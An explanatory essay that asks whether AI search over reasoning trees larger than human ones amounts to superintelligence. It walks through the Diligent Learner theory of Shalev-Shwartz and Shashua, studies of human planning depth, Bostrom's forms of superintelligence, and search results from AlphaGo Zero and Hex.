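# Do reasoning trees deeper and broader than human thought imply superintelligence?

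## What a reasoning tree is and what the claim says

A reasoning tree is a branching record of attempts to solve a problem. The root is the problem, each node below it is one step of reasoning, and each path down from the root is one attempt. Most paths fail, and when one does, the solver returns to an earlier node and tries a different step, until it finds a solution or runs out of time.

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have thought of reasoning this way since the field began. In 1955 Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a landmark book on mathematical logic. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, as Skycak recounts in *The First Wave of AI*. Later programs solved school algebra and geometry problems by the same method. Much harder problems had too many paths for the computers of the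 1960s to search, and funders lost patience.

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have revived interest in the idea. They can write out intermediate steps before answering (a "chain of thought"), including failed attempts and new ones. So a machine might build larger reasoning trees than any person could. Whether that would make it superintelligent is a separate question. Superintelligence means ability far beyond the best humans across most intellectual fields, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else doesn't qualify.

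### A small proof, drawn as a tree

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, explain the idea with a short piece of number theory. The task is to prove that no coprime positive integers a, b and c satisfy a² + b² = 6c². (Coprime integers share no factor above 1.)

Their imagined solver first tries to show that one side is always bigger than the other. It assumes that a is smaller than b and splits the problem into cases by where c falls. If c is the largest, then a² + b² < 2c² < 6c², and the two sides can't be equal. But if c is the smallest, the comparison doesn't determine how a² + b² relates to 6c², and the solver is stuck. The problem is the whole plan of comparing sizes, so repairing the last step won't help, and the solver goes back to the root.

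Its next idea is to compare remainders. If the two sides leave different remainders when divided by some number k, they can't be equal. An expert choosing k would look at the coefficient 6 and try its prime factors, 2 and 3. With k = 2, the right side is even, so a² + b² must be even too, which means that a and b are both even or both odd. They can't both be even, since they are coprime, but they could both be odd, so there is no contradiction. This time the solver goes back only as far as the choice of k and tries k = 3. The right side then leaves remainder 0. A square leaves remainder 0 if its root is divisible by 3 and 1 otherwise. At most one of a and b is divisible by 3, so the left side leaves remainder 1 or 2. The two sides therefore can't be equal, which completes the proof.

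The tree has thirteen nodes, two of which only record a return to an earlier point. Six nodes, including the root, form the "golden path," the complete chain of correct steps from problem to solution, which is all a textbook would print.

Even in this toy case, "failed" is hard to define. The attempt with k = 2 could have been saved. If a and b are both odd, a² + b² leaves remainder 2 on division by 8, while 6c² leaves 0 or 6, which also gives a proof. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count a partial chain as correct if some continuation of it, within a maximum length, reaches a valid solution. By that definition, the step their solver abandons was correct. This causes no problem here, but whether a line has failed can depend on how far someone is willing to follow it.

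*Depth* is the number of steps along a path, which is five for the golden path above. *Breadth* is the number of alternatives tried at a step, which is two at both the root and the choice of k. The *generator*, a language model in the systems at issue, proposes the next step. The *verifier* judges whether reasoning or an answer is correct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call it a validator, and theirs takes the problem, the chain of steps and the answer and returns yes or no. The generator's task is harder because it starts with only the problem.

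*Backtracking* means abandoning a failed line and resuming from an earlier node, ideally the latest one from which a solution can still be reached. In the example, the solver backtracks once to the root and once to the choice of k. A solver that confused the two situations would either discard a good plan or keep refining a bad one.

### The arithmetic of branching

A problem that takes 20 steps, with 10 options at each, has 10²⁰ possible paths. A computer that checked a billion paths every second would need about three thousand years to check them all. A machine a thousand times faster could search only three steps deeper in the same time.

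A good generator reduces the other number, the 10 options at each step. If it can narrow them to two and keep the right one, the 10²⁰ paths shrink to 2²⁰, about a million, and the same computer finishes in a thousandth of a second. The gain is larger in real mathematics, where the options at each step are all the paragraphs anyone could write next, nearly all of them useless. A model trained on a lot of number theory will suggest remainders within a few tries, which a random text generator would never do.

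But even with fewer options per step, the number of paths becomes unmanageable on longer problems. With two options per step, a 60-step problem has about 10¹⁸ paths, and the fast computer would again need decades. A generator that commits to one option at each step also usually fails on long problems. If each step has a 90% chance of being right and the solver never backtracks, it gets through 20 steps about 12% of the time and 100 steps about three times in 100,000.

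A solver needs far fewer tries if it knows where to return after a failure. Suppose it picks at random among ten options at each step, only one of which is right, but whenever a line fails, it goes back to exactly the point where it went wrong. It then needs ten tries per step on average, and because the tries at different steps now add instead of multiplying, a 20-step problem takes about 200 tries. Each wrong try may lead through many further steps before the failure shows, but 200 such tries are still trivial compared with 10²⁰.

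Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a bound of this sort for their own learner, in which the number of returns grows only a little faster than the depth. The calculation works only if the chance of picking a right step holds up as the chain gets longer and the returns land in the right place, both of which the toy version assumes.

### How far people look ahead

How big are human reasoning trees? Psychologists have mostly studied this in board games, where they can count moves.

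One limit is memory. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, start from the usual estimate that short-term memory holds about seven chunks, where a chunk is a familiar group of things that the mind handles as one item. They showed players, from class A to grandmaster, up to five chess positions for five seconds each and asked the players to recall them. Recall got worse with more positions, but the experts still remembered more pieces than the original theory of chunks predicts, so training stretches the limit without removing it. If each node takes up one chunk, even the thirteen-node tree above is too big to hold in the head at once. People manage by forgetting the failed branches or writing them down.

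In the classic work on search, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud in the 1940s. On average, top players and good ones searched in much the same way, considering about 35 positions, trying about four first moves, and looking at most six or seven half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one player). The best players differed in which moves they chose to examine. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

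Campitelli and Gobet later gave players more complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper and faster, and generated more nodes. De Groot may have found less of a difference in search because his positions didn't demand much calculation.

The most careful measurement of how far ahead people plan is in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has roughly 10¹⁶ positions, far too many to memorize, but is simple enough to model. The researchers wrote a program meant to play as people do. It scores positions by counting simple patterns, extends the most promising line first, drops branches that look poor, and occasionally misses a pattern. They fitted the program's settings to each person's moves and used the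 length of its main line to estimate how far ahead that person planned.

The best fit was 4 to 6 moves. Thirty people then played over five sessions, and their estimated depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on Elo, the scale used for chess ratings. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Estimated depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a phone version of the game.

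The figure of 4 to 6 moves is probably a little too high. Players reported fewer moves, as did earlier studies. The program also tends to keep searching after its choice is settled, and the estimate fell when the researchers gave it a rule for stopping early. The researchers add that people plan the first few moves concretely and the later ones loosely.

In the same work, thirty people played with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Given more time, they planned deeper but didn't play any better. In the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the gain from the extra depth. This is a single experiment with a simple game, so it is only limited evidence against the idea that bigger trees mean better thinking.

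Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study within a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead. Recognizing patterns may help experts look ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that experts were better at reconstructing specifically the patterns that matter in the game, and suggest that this lets them evaluate more positions in the same time and so search a deeper tree.

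By these numbers, a program can easily exceed a human tree. Chess players look a handful of moves ahead and consider a few dozen positions. A crude program can list a million positions in a moment, yet it may still play terrible chess. A much harder standard is what people can explore together, with paper, colleagues and libraries. For example, a theorem that took mathematicians a century to prove lies at the end of a path through a tree that no single person ever held in mind. A machine whose trees exceeded those would be far more impressive, so anyone who describes trees as beyond human capacity should say which standard they mean.

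### What kind of superintelligence

"Superintelligence" is ambiguous too. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote the rest of his definition, which requires this "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarizes the chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that distinguishes three forms.

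- A **speed** superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A **collective** superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that split into parts. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, add that the whole must vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains.
- A **quality** superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't, whatever its speed advantage on ordinary ones.

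Reasoning trees match these forms fairly well. Breadth suits a collective, because a thousand copies of a model can try a thousand values of k at once. Depth can't be divided that way, because later lines of a proof depend on earlier ones, so a very deep path needs a fast reasoner or a long time. The reading-group guide makes a similar point about finding a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner.

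Quality is the difficult case. A larger tree made of steps that any competent mathematician might propose seems to be more of the same reasoning. It becomes something else if the generator proposes steps that no person would think of, or if the tree is so large that no one would ever have found the solution by hand. In the second case, quality is hard to separate from speed. A patient person with enough paper could in principle search any finite tree, but at one path a second, 10²⁰ paths would take about three trillion years, so in practice the person couldn't do it.

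Bostrom thinks the distinction between the three forms matters less in the long run than at the start. They differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually produce the others, so they can all reach the same things in the end. This claim is about what a superintelligence might go on to build, so we can't use it to determine whether a given search program is a superintelligence.

### The claim, and five premises under it

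Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, of the company AA-I, published their paper in July 2025. Most of it concerns a training method called the Diligent Learner and a theorem that, under certain assumptions, this method learns to solve problems by searching and backtracking. At the end of the introduction, they make the bigger claim that their method opens the possibility for artificial agents to build "reasoning trees of depth and breadth exceeding human cognitive capacities", and so may be a concrete step toward superintelligent systems.

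This sentence is cautious. It includes the words "possibility" and "may", describes only a step, and doesn't claim that bigger trees imply superintelligence. That stronger conclusion would require something like the following five premises to all be true.

1. **Hard problems are solved by search over steps.** Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer this as an observation: on complex tasks the right next step seldom follows from the earlier ones, and a reasoner finds out only in hindsight which direction was good. They say that this is frequently so, which leaves room for exceptions. Long multiplication needs no search, and de Groot's masters seem to have done much of their work before any search began.

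2. **A model can learn to propose correct steps with a probability that doesn't vanish with depth.** Call this probability γ, the chance that the next proposed step keeps a correct partial solution completable. It needn't be high. One in ten would do, as the arithmetic above shows. But it has to stay above some fixed floor at step 500 as well as at step 5. If it sinks toward zero, a machine can grow an enormous tree with no golden path in it.

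3. **The model can learn where to return after failure.** The thought is that hindsight is easier than foresight, so a solver that couldn't have known which way to go can still work out, once it's deep in trouble, where it left the road. Without this the paths go back to multiplying.

4. **Finished reasoning can be reliably checked.** Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a reliable validator. They defend the assumption by pointing to the many problems for which checking a solution is much easier than finding one, as when a teacher marks a student's worked derivation. If the checker is unreliable, the search still stops and reports success, and the answer may be wrong.

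5. **Trees beyond human size yield superhuman results in enough fields to count as superintelligence.** The theorem doesn't touch this. It concerns problems drawn from the same source as the training examples, and it contains no measure of human ability. Critics of the inference have aimed most of their fire here.

The theorem assumes the second, third and fourth of these and derives a learner that solves problems. So a reader can accept the proof and still doubt the conclusion, either because the assumptions fail for real models or because success at search isn't enough for superintelligence.

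The premises may also hold in some fields and not in others. In mathematics, a wrong step is often noticeable within a page, and a finished proof can be checked line by line. Bostrom's definition also includes general wisdom and social skills, and it's hard to say what a verifier for those would look like, or how long it takes to find out that a political decision was bad. How many fields count as "enough" in the last premise therefore depends a good deal on how many satisfy the three before it.

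## The theoretical case: a learner that searches and backtracks

Some tasks are very hard to learn from answers alone. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove this for a simplified multiplication task, in which the learner must find one digit of a product while ignoring carries. The digits of one number are in a scrambled order that the learner has to discover. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training neural networks, works by making many small corrections, and the number it needs for this task grows exponentially with the length of the numbers.

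If the training examples show the working, ordinary multiplication becomes much easier to learn, because each line follows from the lines above it by a fixed rule. Earlier theories of chain of thought cover this case. They assume that a single rule predicts every next word of the reasoning exactly, and show that a learner that can find such rules will reason correctly from start to finish. But such working usually comes from a known algorithm, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask why anyone would bother to learn it. Human proofs are also much messier. Two textbooks will phrase the same step differently, and often nobody can tell which step is right without trying it.

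Their own theory makes weaker assumptions. It works with whole reasoning steps instead of words, and it allows most of the model's proposals to be wrong.

### What the theorem assumes

The learner trains only on golden paths. Textbooks rarely include failed attempts, and a book that did would still miss most of the mistakes that a particular model makes. The main theorem is that a model can learn to reason from such examples under two conditions:

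1. **It can learn to propose steps.** For some fixed γ above zero, there is an efficient learner that produces, for every position in the chain, a model whose next step is correct with probability at least γ.
2. **It can learn where to return.** There is an efficient learner that takes a long enough incorrect chain and finds the latest node from which a solution was still within reach.

"Efficient" has its usual meaning from *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). With high probability, the result must be right on all but a small fraction ε of cases. For proposing steps, the model only needs at least a γ chance of giving a correct next step to count as right.

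Under this condition, if γ is 0.2, four proposals in five can be useless, but there can be hardly any situations in which the model would never propose the right step, however often it tried. A student who guesses badly but not hopelessly at everything would meet the condition, while one who is brilliant at algebra but can't do geometry at all would fail it unless geometry almost never came up.

Both of the theorem's conditions also implicitly depend on a verifier to determine which chains are correct, so an unreliable verifier would undermine both.

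### Two puzzles that defeat imitation

The obvious way to use golden paths is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to predict each step of a worked example from the example's earlier steps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct two puzzles on which this fails.

The parity puzzle can be pictured as a row of 2n coins, each worth +1 for heads or −1 for tails. Half of the coins matter, in a fixed order hidden from the learner. The solution first multiplies all n of these coins together. It then multiplies the result by the third coin in the hidden order, then the fourth, and so on, stopping before the last two. Multiplying by a coin a second time cancels it, because (±1)² = 1, so the final answer is the product of the first two and last two coins in the hidden order.

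The opening step is hard to learn because flipping any one of the n coins flips the result. Identifying most of the coins that matter therefore helps no more than identifying none, and SGD needs exponentially many corrections to learn the rule. In any reasonable time, the model does no better than chance on this step, getting it right half the time. The later steps are easy, since each depends only on the previous result and one coin. In training, the model is given the correct opening step, so it predicts the rest almost perfectly, including the answer. In use, it has to build on its own opening step, and when that is wrong, every later result is wrong too.

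After one error, the model receives inputs unlike those it trained on, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call *distribution drift*. With 20 copies of the puzzle side by side, this drift means that a model with almost no training error on the answer would get all 20 answers right only about once in a million attempts.

The model could avoid the problem by learning the four-coin rule, which depends only on the input. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't find it, because "multiply the last result by one coin" is simpler and never fails on the training data.

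The other puzzle is a kind of maze with two parallel corridors. A walker can enter either one without penalty, but only the top corridor has an exit at its end. At alternate stages, the walker can go straight on or cross to the other corridor, and a bit of the input determines which of these moves adds a penalty of 1 and which adds none. At the stages in between, the walker can only go straight on, without penalty. The task is to write down, room by room, the route with the lowest total penalty.

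After the first room, the model only has to take the free passage each time. But the right corridor at the start depends on whether the free route crosses an even or an odd number of times. This is a parity problem again, so the model guesses. If it guesses wrong, it follows the free passages to the end of the bottom corridor and finds no exit.

No four-coin shortcut can help here, because the answer is the whole route. Backtracking does help. Learning to choose the right corridor in advance takes an exponential amount of training, but reaching a dead end is enough to show that the first choice was wrong. If 20 of these mazes are joined in a row, a model that can't backtrack gets through all of them about once in a million attempts. If it returns to the start of the current maze at each dead end and guesses again, it needs about two tries per maze, or 40 in all.

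Both puzzles are artificial, and each has an easier solution. A walker who starts at the exit and follows the free passages backward never has to guess, because each room has only one free passage leading back. In the parity puzzle, every step would be easy to learn if the worked examples built up the opening product one coin at a time. So the puzzles show what goes wrong when a worked example contains a leap that the learner can't copy. Such leaps aren't rare in mathematics, where a proof may begin with "consider the following function", but we can't infer from two constructed puzzles how often they occur.

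### Why the usual kinds of search fail too

If supervised fine-tuning fails for lack of search, adding an existing search method may still not fix it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go through the main methods and argue that each can fail.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model to propose steps and score how promising they look. One version searches breadth-first, keeping the best few partial chains at each level. This works only if early scores help predict which chains will succeed. In the parity puzzle with many copies, every partial result looks random to the scorer for about the first half of the chain, so the search keeps the right one only by luck. Yao and colleagues used this version on problems two or three steps deep and switched to a depth-first version for small crosswords, which took ten steps.

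The depth-first version follows one line of reasoning until the scorer rejects it, then goes back one step. If the mistake came at the start of a long chain, the solver has to work through exponentially many variations of the ending before it reaches the mistake.

*Monte Carlo tree search* estimates the value of a step by playing out continuations to the end and seeing how many succeed. It then explores more from the steps that did well. In the row of 20 mazes, only about one play-out in a million succeeds, so nearly all the estimates are zero and give the search no guidance.

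Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In a common form called GRPO, the model writes a group of complete attempts at each problem, and training strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. When every attempt fails, none is above average, so there is nothing to strengthen. With groups of 64 and a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, only about one group in 16,000 would contain a success. Many researchers hope that models trained this way will discover backtracking by themselves, writing things like "wait, let's go back". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua doubt that this will happen on problems where early success is so rare.

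They also consider rewarding the model directly for returning to the golden path. But a step off the path may be the same logical step in different words, so the reward would punish good reasoning. A model rewarded for every return may also learn to give up too soon.

A teacher could supply the failures instead. In ASTRO (Kim et al., 2025), a model trains on search trees produced by Monte Carlo tree search. This training can't help with problems that the tree search fails to solve. Learning to recover from the teacher's mistakes also may not prepare the model to recover from its own.

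The method most similar to the Diligent Learner is *reverse curriculum* reinforcement learning, from Xi and colleagues (2024). The model first sees all of a worked example except the last step, then all except the last two, and so on, so it always starts near something it can already solve. On the maze, this works until the model has to choose a corridor. Half the time it ends up at the dead end, which never appears in the worked examples. There it may stop, or write down the exit as if it had got there. Training then rewards the lucky guesses, which only adds examples of a parity problem that SGD can't learn. To get past this, the model would have to try backtracking by chance, return to the right place and finish correctly from there.

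These arguments prove that each method can fail, not that it does fail on real mathematics or code. Other theorists are more hopeful about reinforcement learning. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a theoretical case that, compared with supervised fine-tuning, it helps models learn to backtrack efficiently. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward.)

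The comparison with Tree of Thoughts also has a gap. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that Tree of Thoughts fails on the parity puzzle with many copies, and they say that their own learner succeeds there. But in their setup, the opening step covers all n copies at once, so a learner that has to guess it is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There is then no fixed γ, and their theorem doesn't apply. Their one-line supporting remark covers only the single-copy puzzles. The gap looks easy to repair by making each copy's opening result a separate step. Each guess is then right half the time, and the four-coin rule shows which guess was wrong. Tree of Thoughts would still fail on this version. The row of mazes doesn't have this problem, because its guesses come one after another.

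### Training from the last step backward

The Diligent Learner also works backward through the examples, but it adds explicit lessons in when and where to return. At each point, the model can write a new step, give a final answer or name an earlier node on the current path to go back to. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Show the model every worked example without its last step, and train it to supply that step.
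2. Have the model write B last steps of its own, and let the verifier mark them. The accepted ones become new examples of how to finish, and the rejected ones become examples of going back one step.
3. Train on the enlarged set. The model can now finish chains that are one step from the end.
4. Move one step earlier. Train the model on the next step in each example, have it propose B candidates for that step, and let it try to finish each one using what it learned in earlier rounds.
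5. If a candidate leads to a solution, add the steps along the way as examples to imitate, and add the dead ends as examples of returning to the successful path. If a candidate leads nowhere, label all its dead ends with a return to the point just before it.
6. Train again, and repeat until the model starts from the problem alone.

The five-step proof about a² + b² = 6c² from the opening section illustrates this. In the fourth round, the model receives the problem and the plan of comparing remainders, and it proposes values of k. It has already learned to finish from k = 3. Suppose it also proposes k = 2 and gets stuck. The training set then gains a dead end labeled "return to the choice of k". In the fifth round, the model receives only the problem and proposes whole plans. If comparing sizes leads nowhere, those dead ends get the label "return to the root".

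The model produced both failures rather than taking them from a textbook, so it learns to recover from mistakes it actually makes, which remedies distribution drift.

Each trial run is allowed a limited number of dead ends, roughly proportional to the number of steps remaining. The earlier rounds guarantee that this is enough for a run that starts from a good candidate. The limit is needed because a run from a bad candidate would fail however many dead ends it was allowed, and its tree could otherwise grow exponentially.

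Because of the budget, the guarantee covers only candidates that can reach a solution within the number of steps the textbook took. For example, if rescuing the attempt with k = 2 takes longer than the printed proof, the solver may run out of budget and label a sound idea as a mistake. This does no harm when the textbook route works, but it biases the learner toward the routes its textbooks took.

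### How many failures the search can afford

Once training has succeeded, the question is how large a tree the solver needs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua answer it with a lemma. Let T_max be the depth at which the solver must turn back, set just above the length of the longest correct chain. Choose a small tolerance δ, and allow at most B attempts at each node, where

B = ⌈ln(T_max/δ) / γ⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the model is good enough at proposing steps and returning, the solver finds a correct chain with probability at least 1 − 4δ. Along the way, it abandons at most (B − 1)(T_max − 1) lines.

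In the proof, the chance that all B attempts at a node fail is (1 − γ)^B, which is less than e^(−γB). The formula for B makes this at most δ/T_max. Since the chain has fewer than T_max steps, the chance of getting stuck anywhere along it is below δ. The rest of the allowed failure probability covers backtracking to the wrong place, nodes where the model has no decent chance of a good step, and some slack in the inequalities.

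Suppose γ is 0.2, T_max is 50 and δ is 0.05. Then B is 35, the solver abandons at most 1,666 lines, and it succeeds at least 80% of the time. A solver that never backtracked would have to get 49 steps right in a row, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³⁵.

Real performance should be better than the bound. Putting the same numbers into the longer expression from the middle of the proof gives a success rate of about 96%. A step with a one-in-five chance of success also takes five tries on average, so a typical search would abandon about 200 lines.

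Greater depth costs surprisingly little, as the same calculation shows for a limit ten times as large:

| With γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 | T_max = 50 | T_max = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts allowed per node (B) | 35 | 47 |
| Abandoned lines, at most | 1,666 | 22,954 |
| Chance of success without backtracking | 6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁴⁹ |
| Share of cases on which each condition may fail (ε) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

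A lower γ requires more search, but the amount stays manageable as long as γ doesn't keep shrinking with depth. When γ is 0.02, the 50-step search needs up to 346 attempts per node and abandons at most 16,905 lines.

The lemma's requirement in the table's last row is hard to meet. The permitted error is ε = γδ/(2T_max), which is 0.0001 for the 50-step search. So on 9,999 of every 10,000 correct partial chains, the model must have at least a one-in-five chance of a correct next step. It must also return to exactly the right node from 9,999 of every 10,000 incorrect chains. The theorem assumes a PAC learner, which can reach any such standard given enough examples, but this is hard for a real model that has to work out where a long argument went wrong. The standard also gets stricter as the chain gets longer.

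Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua relax this requirement for returns that stop short. A solver that doesn't go back far enough is still on a bad line, so it will fail again and get another chance to return. If half of all returns stopped short, the solver would need about two returns instead of one. Returning too far is worse because it throws away good steps, so they suggest tuning the model to err toward stopping short. They state the relaxed result without writing out a proof. It also requires a fixed chance of going back all the way, which depth-first Tree of Thoughts lacks because it always goes back one step.

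Forgetting makes the search less efficient. After backtracking, the model's input contains only the path from the root to the current node, so the model may repeat a guess that has just failed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose this design because it saves computation and keeps the inputs close to those in training.

Some current reasoning models instead keep their failed attempts in context. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also proves a bound on the number of attempts for this kind of search. Its proof too requires some minimum chance of a correct step, but the model has to identify the earliest mistake only with some fixed probability, and only after that mistake has occurred a certain number of times. This is a much weaker requirement than being right 9,999 times in 10,000, so the strict figure seems to come from one proof and not from backtracking in general.

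### How far the proof reaches

The lemma applies at any depth to any model that meets its conditions, but training limits what the theorem can guarantee. To learn to solve problems from t steps away, the learner needs worked examples with at least t steps. If the longest solution in the training set has 50 steps, the induction stops at 50, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a problem that needs 51. The guarantee also covers only problems like the training examples, so for a model trained on school geometry, it does not extend to research topology.

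This is a problem for the claim about superintelligence, which concerns reasoning trees that exceed human ones. The 50-step search, with up to 35 tries at a single step, easily exceeds what one person can hold in mind. But the stricter standard was what people can explore together on paper. Golden paths come from that kind of work, so a training set of human solutions contains no path deeper than the deepest one people have found.

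The lemma also guarantees that the tree will be small. The search takes at most a couple of thousand attempts, instead of about 10³⁴ blind ones. So the theorem supports a claim about good search much better than one about enormous trees.

The most promising way to go further is for γ to carry over to longer chains. A model that has learned to take the first 50 steps well may take the next 50 just as well. If it can also identify where to return on those longer chains, the lemma applies to them too, and the solver could add its new solutions to the training set and go deeper still. The learner can also go beyond imitation, because it trains on any candidate that leads to an accepted solution, including steps that its textbooks never contained. The proof doesn't rule out this kind of growth, but whether γ will hold up is an empirical question that the proof doesn't settle.

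*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for training a single model to search internally. One is efficiency, and the other is "super"-intelligence, meaning new ways of reasoning that solve kinds of problems that were previously out of reach. The paper found that the public evidence supported the efficiency gains but was weak for "super"-intelligence. That was in January 2025, a long time ago in this field. The theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua is about efficiency, but it reduces 10³⁴ attempts to a couple of thousand. Since nobody could have made 10³⁴ attempts, the distinction between saving effort and solving new kinds of problems is less clear here.

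Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't return to superintelligence in their closing discussion. They leave open whether the guarantees are practical in natural domains. They had not yet scaled the method to large models or tested the assumptions on real data, and they call doing so a key challenge.

Some evidence has since come from doubleAI, a company with Shashua as chief executive and Shalev-Shwartz as chief technology officer. Schweiger (2026), in *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA’s GPU Code*, reports the company's claim that its system WarpSpeed rewrote code in cuGraph, NVIDIA's library for analyzing graphs on its processors. According to the company, the new code ran 3.6 times as fast on average as versions NVIDIA's engineers had refined over a decade, and every routine it tested got faster. doubleAI credits "Diligent Learning", which it describes as an efficient way to search a space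 of ideas when training data are scarce, and a method of checking results that it calls PAC reasoning.

If the figures hold up, this is an impressive result on work that skilled people had already done well. But the figures are the company's own, and they come from a field where a computer can time every candidate. We also can't tell from an average speed-up how much came from the learner, the checking or the underlying language model, or whether the chance of a correct next step stayed above some minimum as the search went deeper.

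## The case from results: search in board games and mathematics

For years, programs that combine search with learning have played Go and chess better than any person. In 2026, AI systems also began to solve mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. This record supports the claim about reasoning trees more strongly than a theorem with untested assumptions can. But a program can improve by searching more or by making better guesses before it searches. Most published results reflect both, so it's often hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the tree.

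### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles in the board game Go. AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It began with random play and learned only from the rules and its own games.

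It consists of a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, but it uses the network's estimates instead of playing lines out to the end. The two parts improve each other in a loop:

1. Start from the current position and follow moves down the tree, at each node taking the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average estimate of the positions already explored beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
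2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, add it and have the network evaluate it.
3. Carry this estimate back up the path, updating Q and N for every move along it.
4. After 1,600 passes, which take about 0.4 seconds, play a move, favoring those that the search tried most often.
5. When the game ends, train the network to match the search's choices and to predict the actual winner. Then play more games with the improved network.

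Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 5%. The search begins with A. A's bonus shrinks with every visit, and if the positions after A turn out badly, its average drops too, so the search turns to B. If B does well, it gets most of the 1,600 visits. Training then raises the network's probability for B, so the next search reaches B sooner and has more time to explore the positions after it.

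In symbols, training reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's estimate of z, π is each move's share of the search's choices, and p is the network's probability for that move.

Unlike the Diligent Learner, AlphaGo Zero needs no worked examples to start. The rules determine the winner of every finished game, so the program can generate its own training data for as long as the computers run.

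AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it twice, once with search and once without search, always playing the network's most probable move.

| Go program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
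| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero is a very clear case of search taking a program past human ability. Its network alone was slightly weaker than the program that beat the European Go champion, but with five seconds of search per move it was far stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol. Search added 2,130 Elo points. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four, and by the same formula, a 2,130-point gap means it loses about one in 200,000.

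Better networks also mattered a lot. Silver and colleagues gave several versions the same thinking time and changed only the network's design. One change added more than 600 points and another added about 600 more. The network had also learned its skill from millions of earlier searches, so the 3,055 points don't measure what it could have done without any search.

The program also rediscovered many standard corner sequences and then came to prefer variations that professionals didn't know. A second network, trained on human games, was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. This is some evidence of what Bostrom calls quality, because the generator had learned to propose steps that strong players wouldn't have considered.

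AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although human beginners learn them early. Each move in a ladder is obvious to a person, but the result may not show until many moves later. The program may therefore have found these long sequences harder than more complicated local fights.

### What a bigger search is worth in Hex

The Go ratings show what search adds to one network. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training would have had the same effect in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex suits this measurement because the board can be any size and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so the best possible score on those boards is known.

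Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero's method that also mastered chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In training, every program searched 64 nodes per move. Jones then let some of the networks trained on the largest board search from 1 to 512 nodes.

Ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search, so a program with a hundredth of the training could keep up by searching about 225 times as many nodes. Few results isolate the effect of search as well as these do. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which refits the data, points out that the search used in training never changed, so all of the improvement along each curve comes from the larger search during play.

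Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search tree grew, so beyond some size, more search helped little. Hex on a small board also limits how strong a program can get, since none can do better than perfect play.

Jones had expected a little compute used for search during play to replace much more compute used for training, and was surprised that the two exchanged at close to one for one. The suggested explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The exchange rate also leaves out that training happens once, while search happens at every move. Extra compute is therefore better used on training for a program that will play millions of games. For a single theorem that someone badly wants to prove, it makes more sense to use the compute on search.

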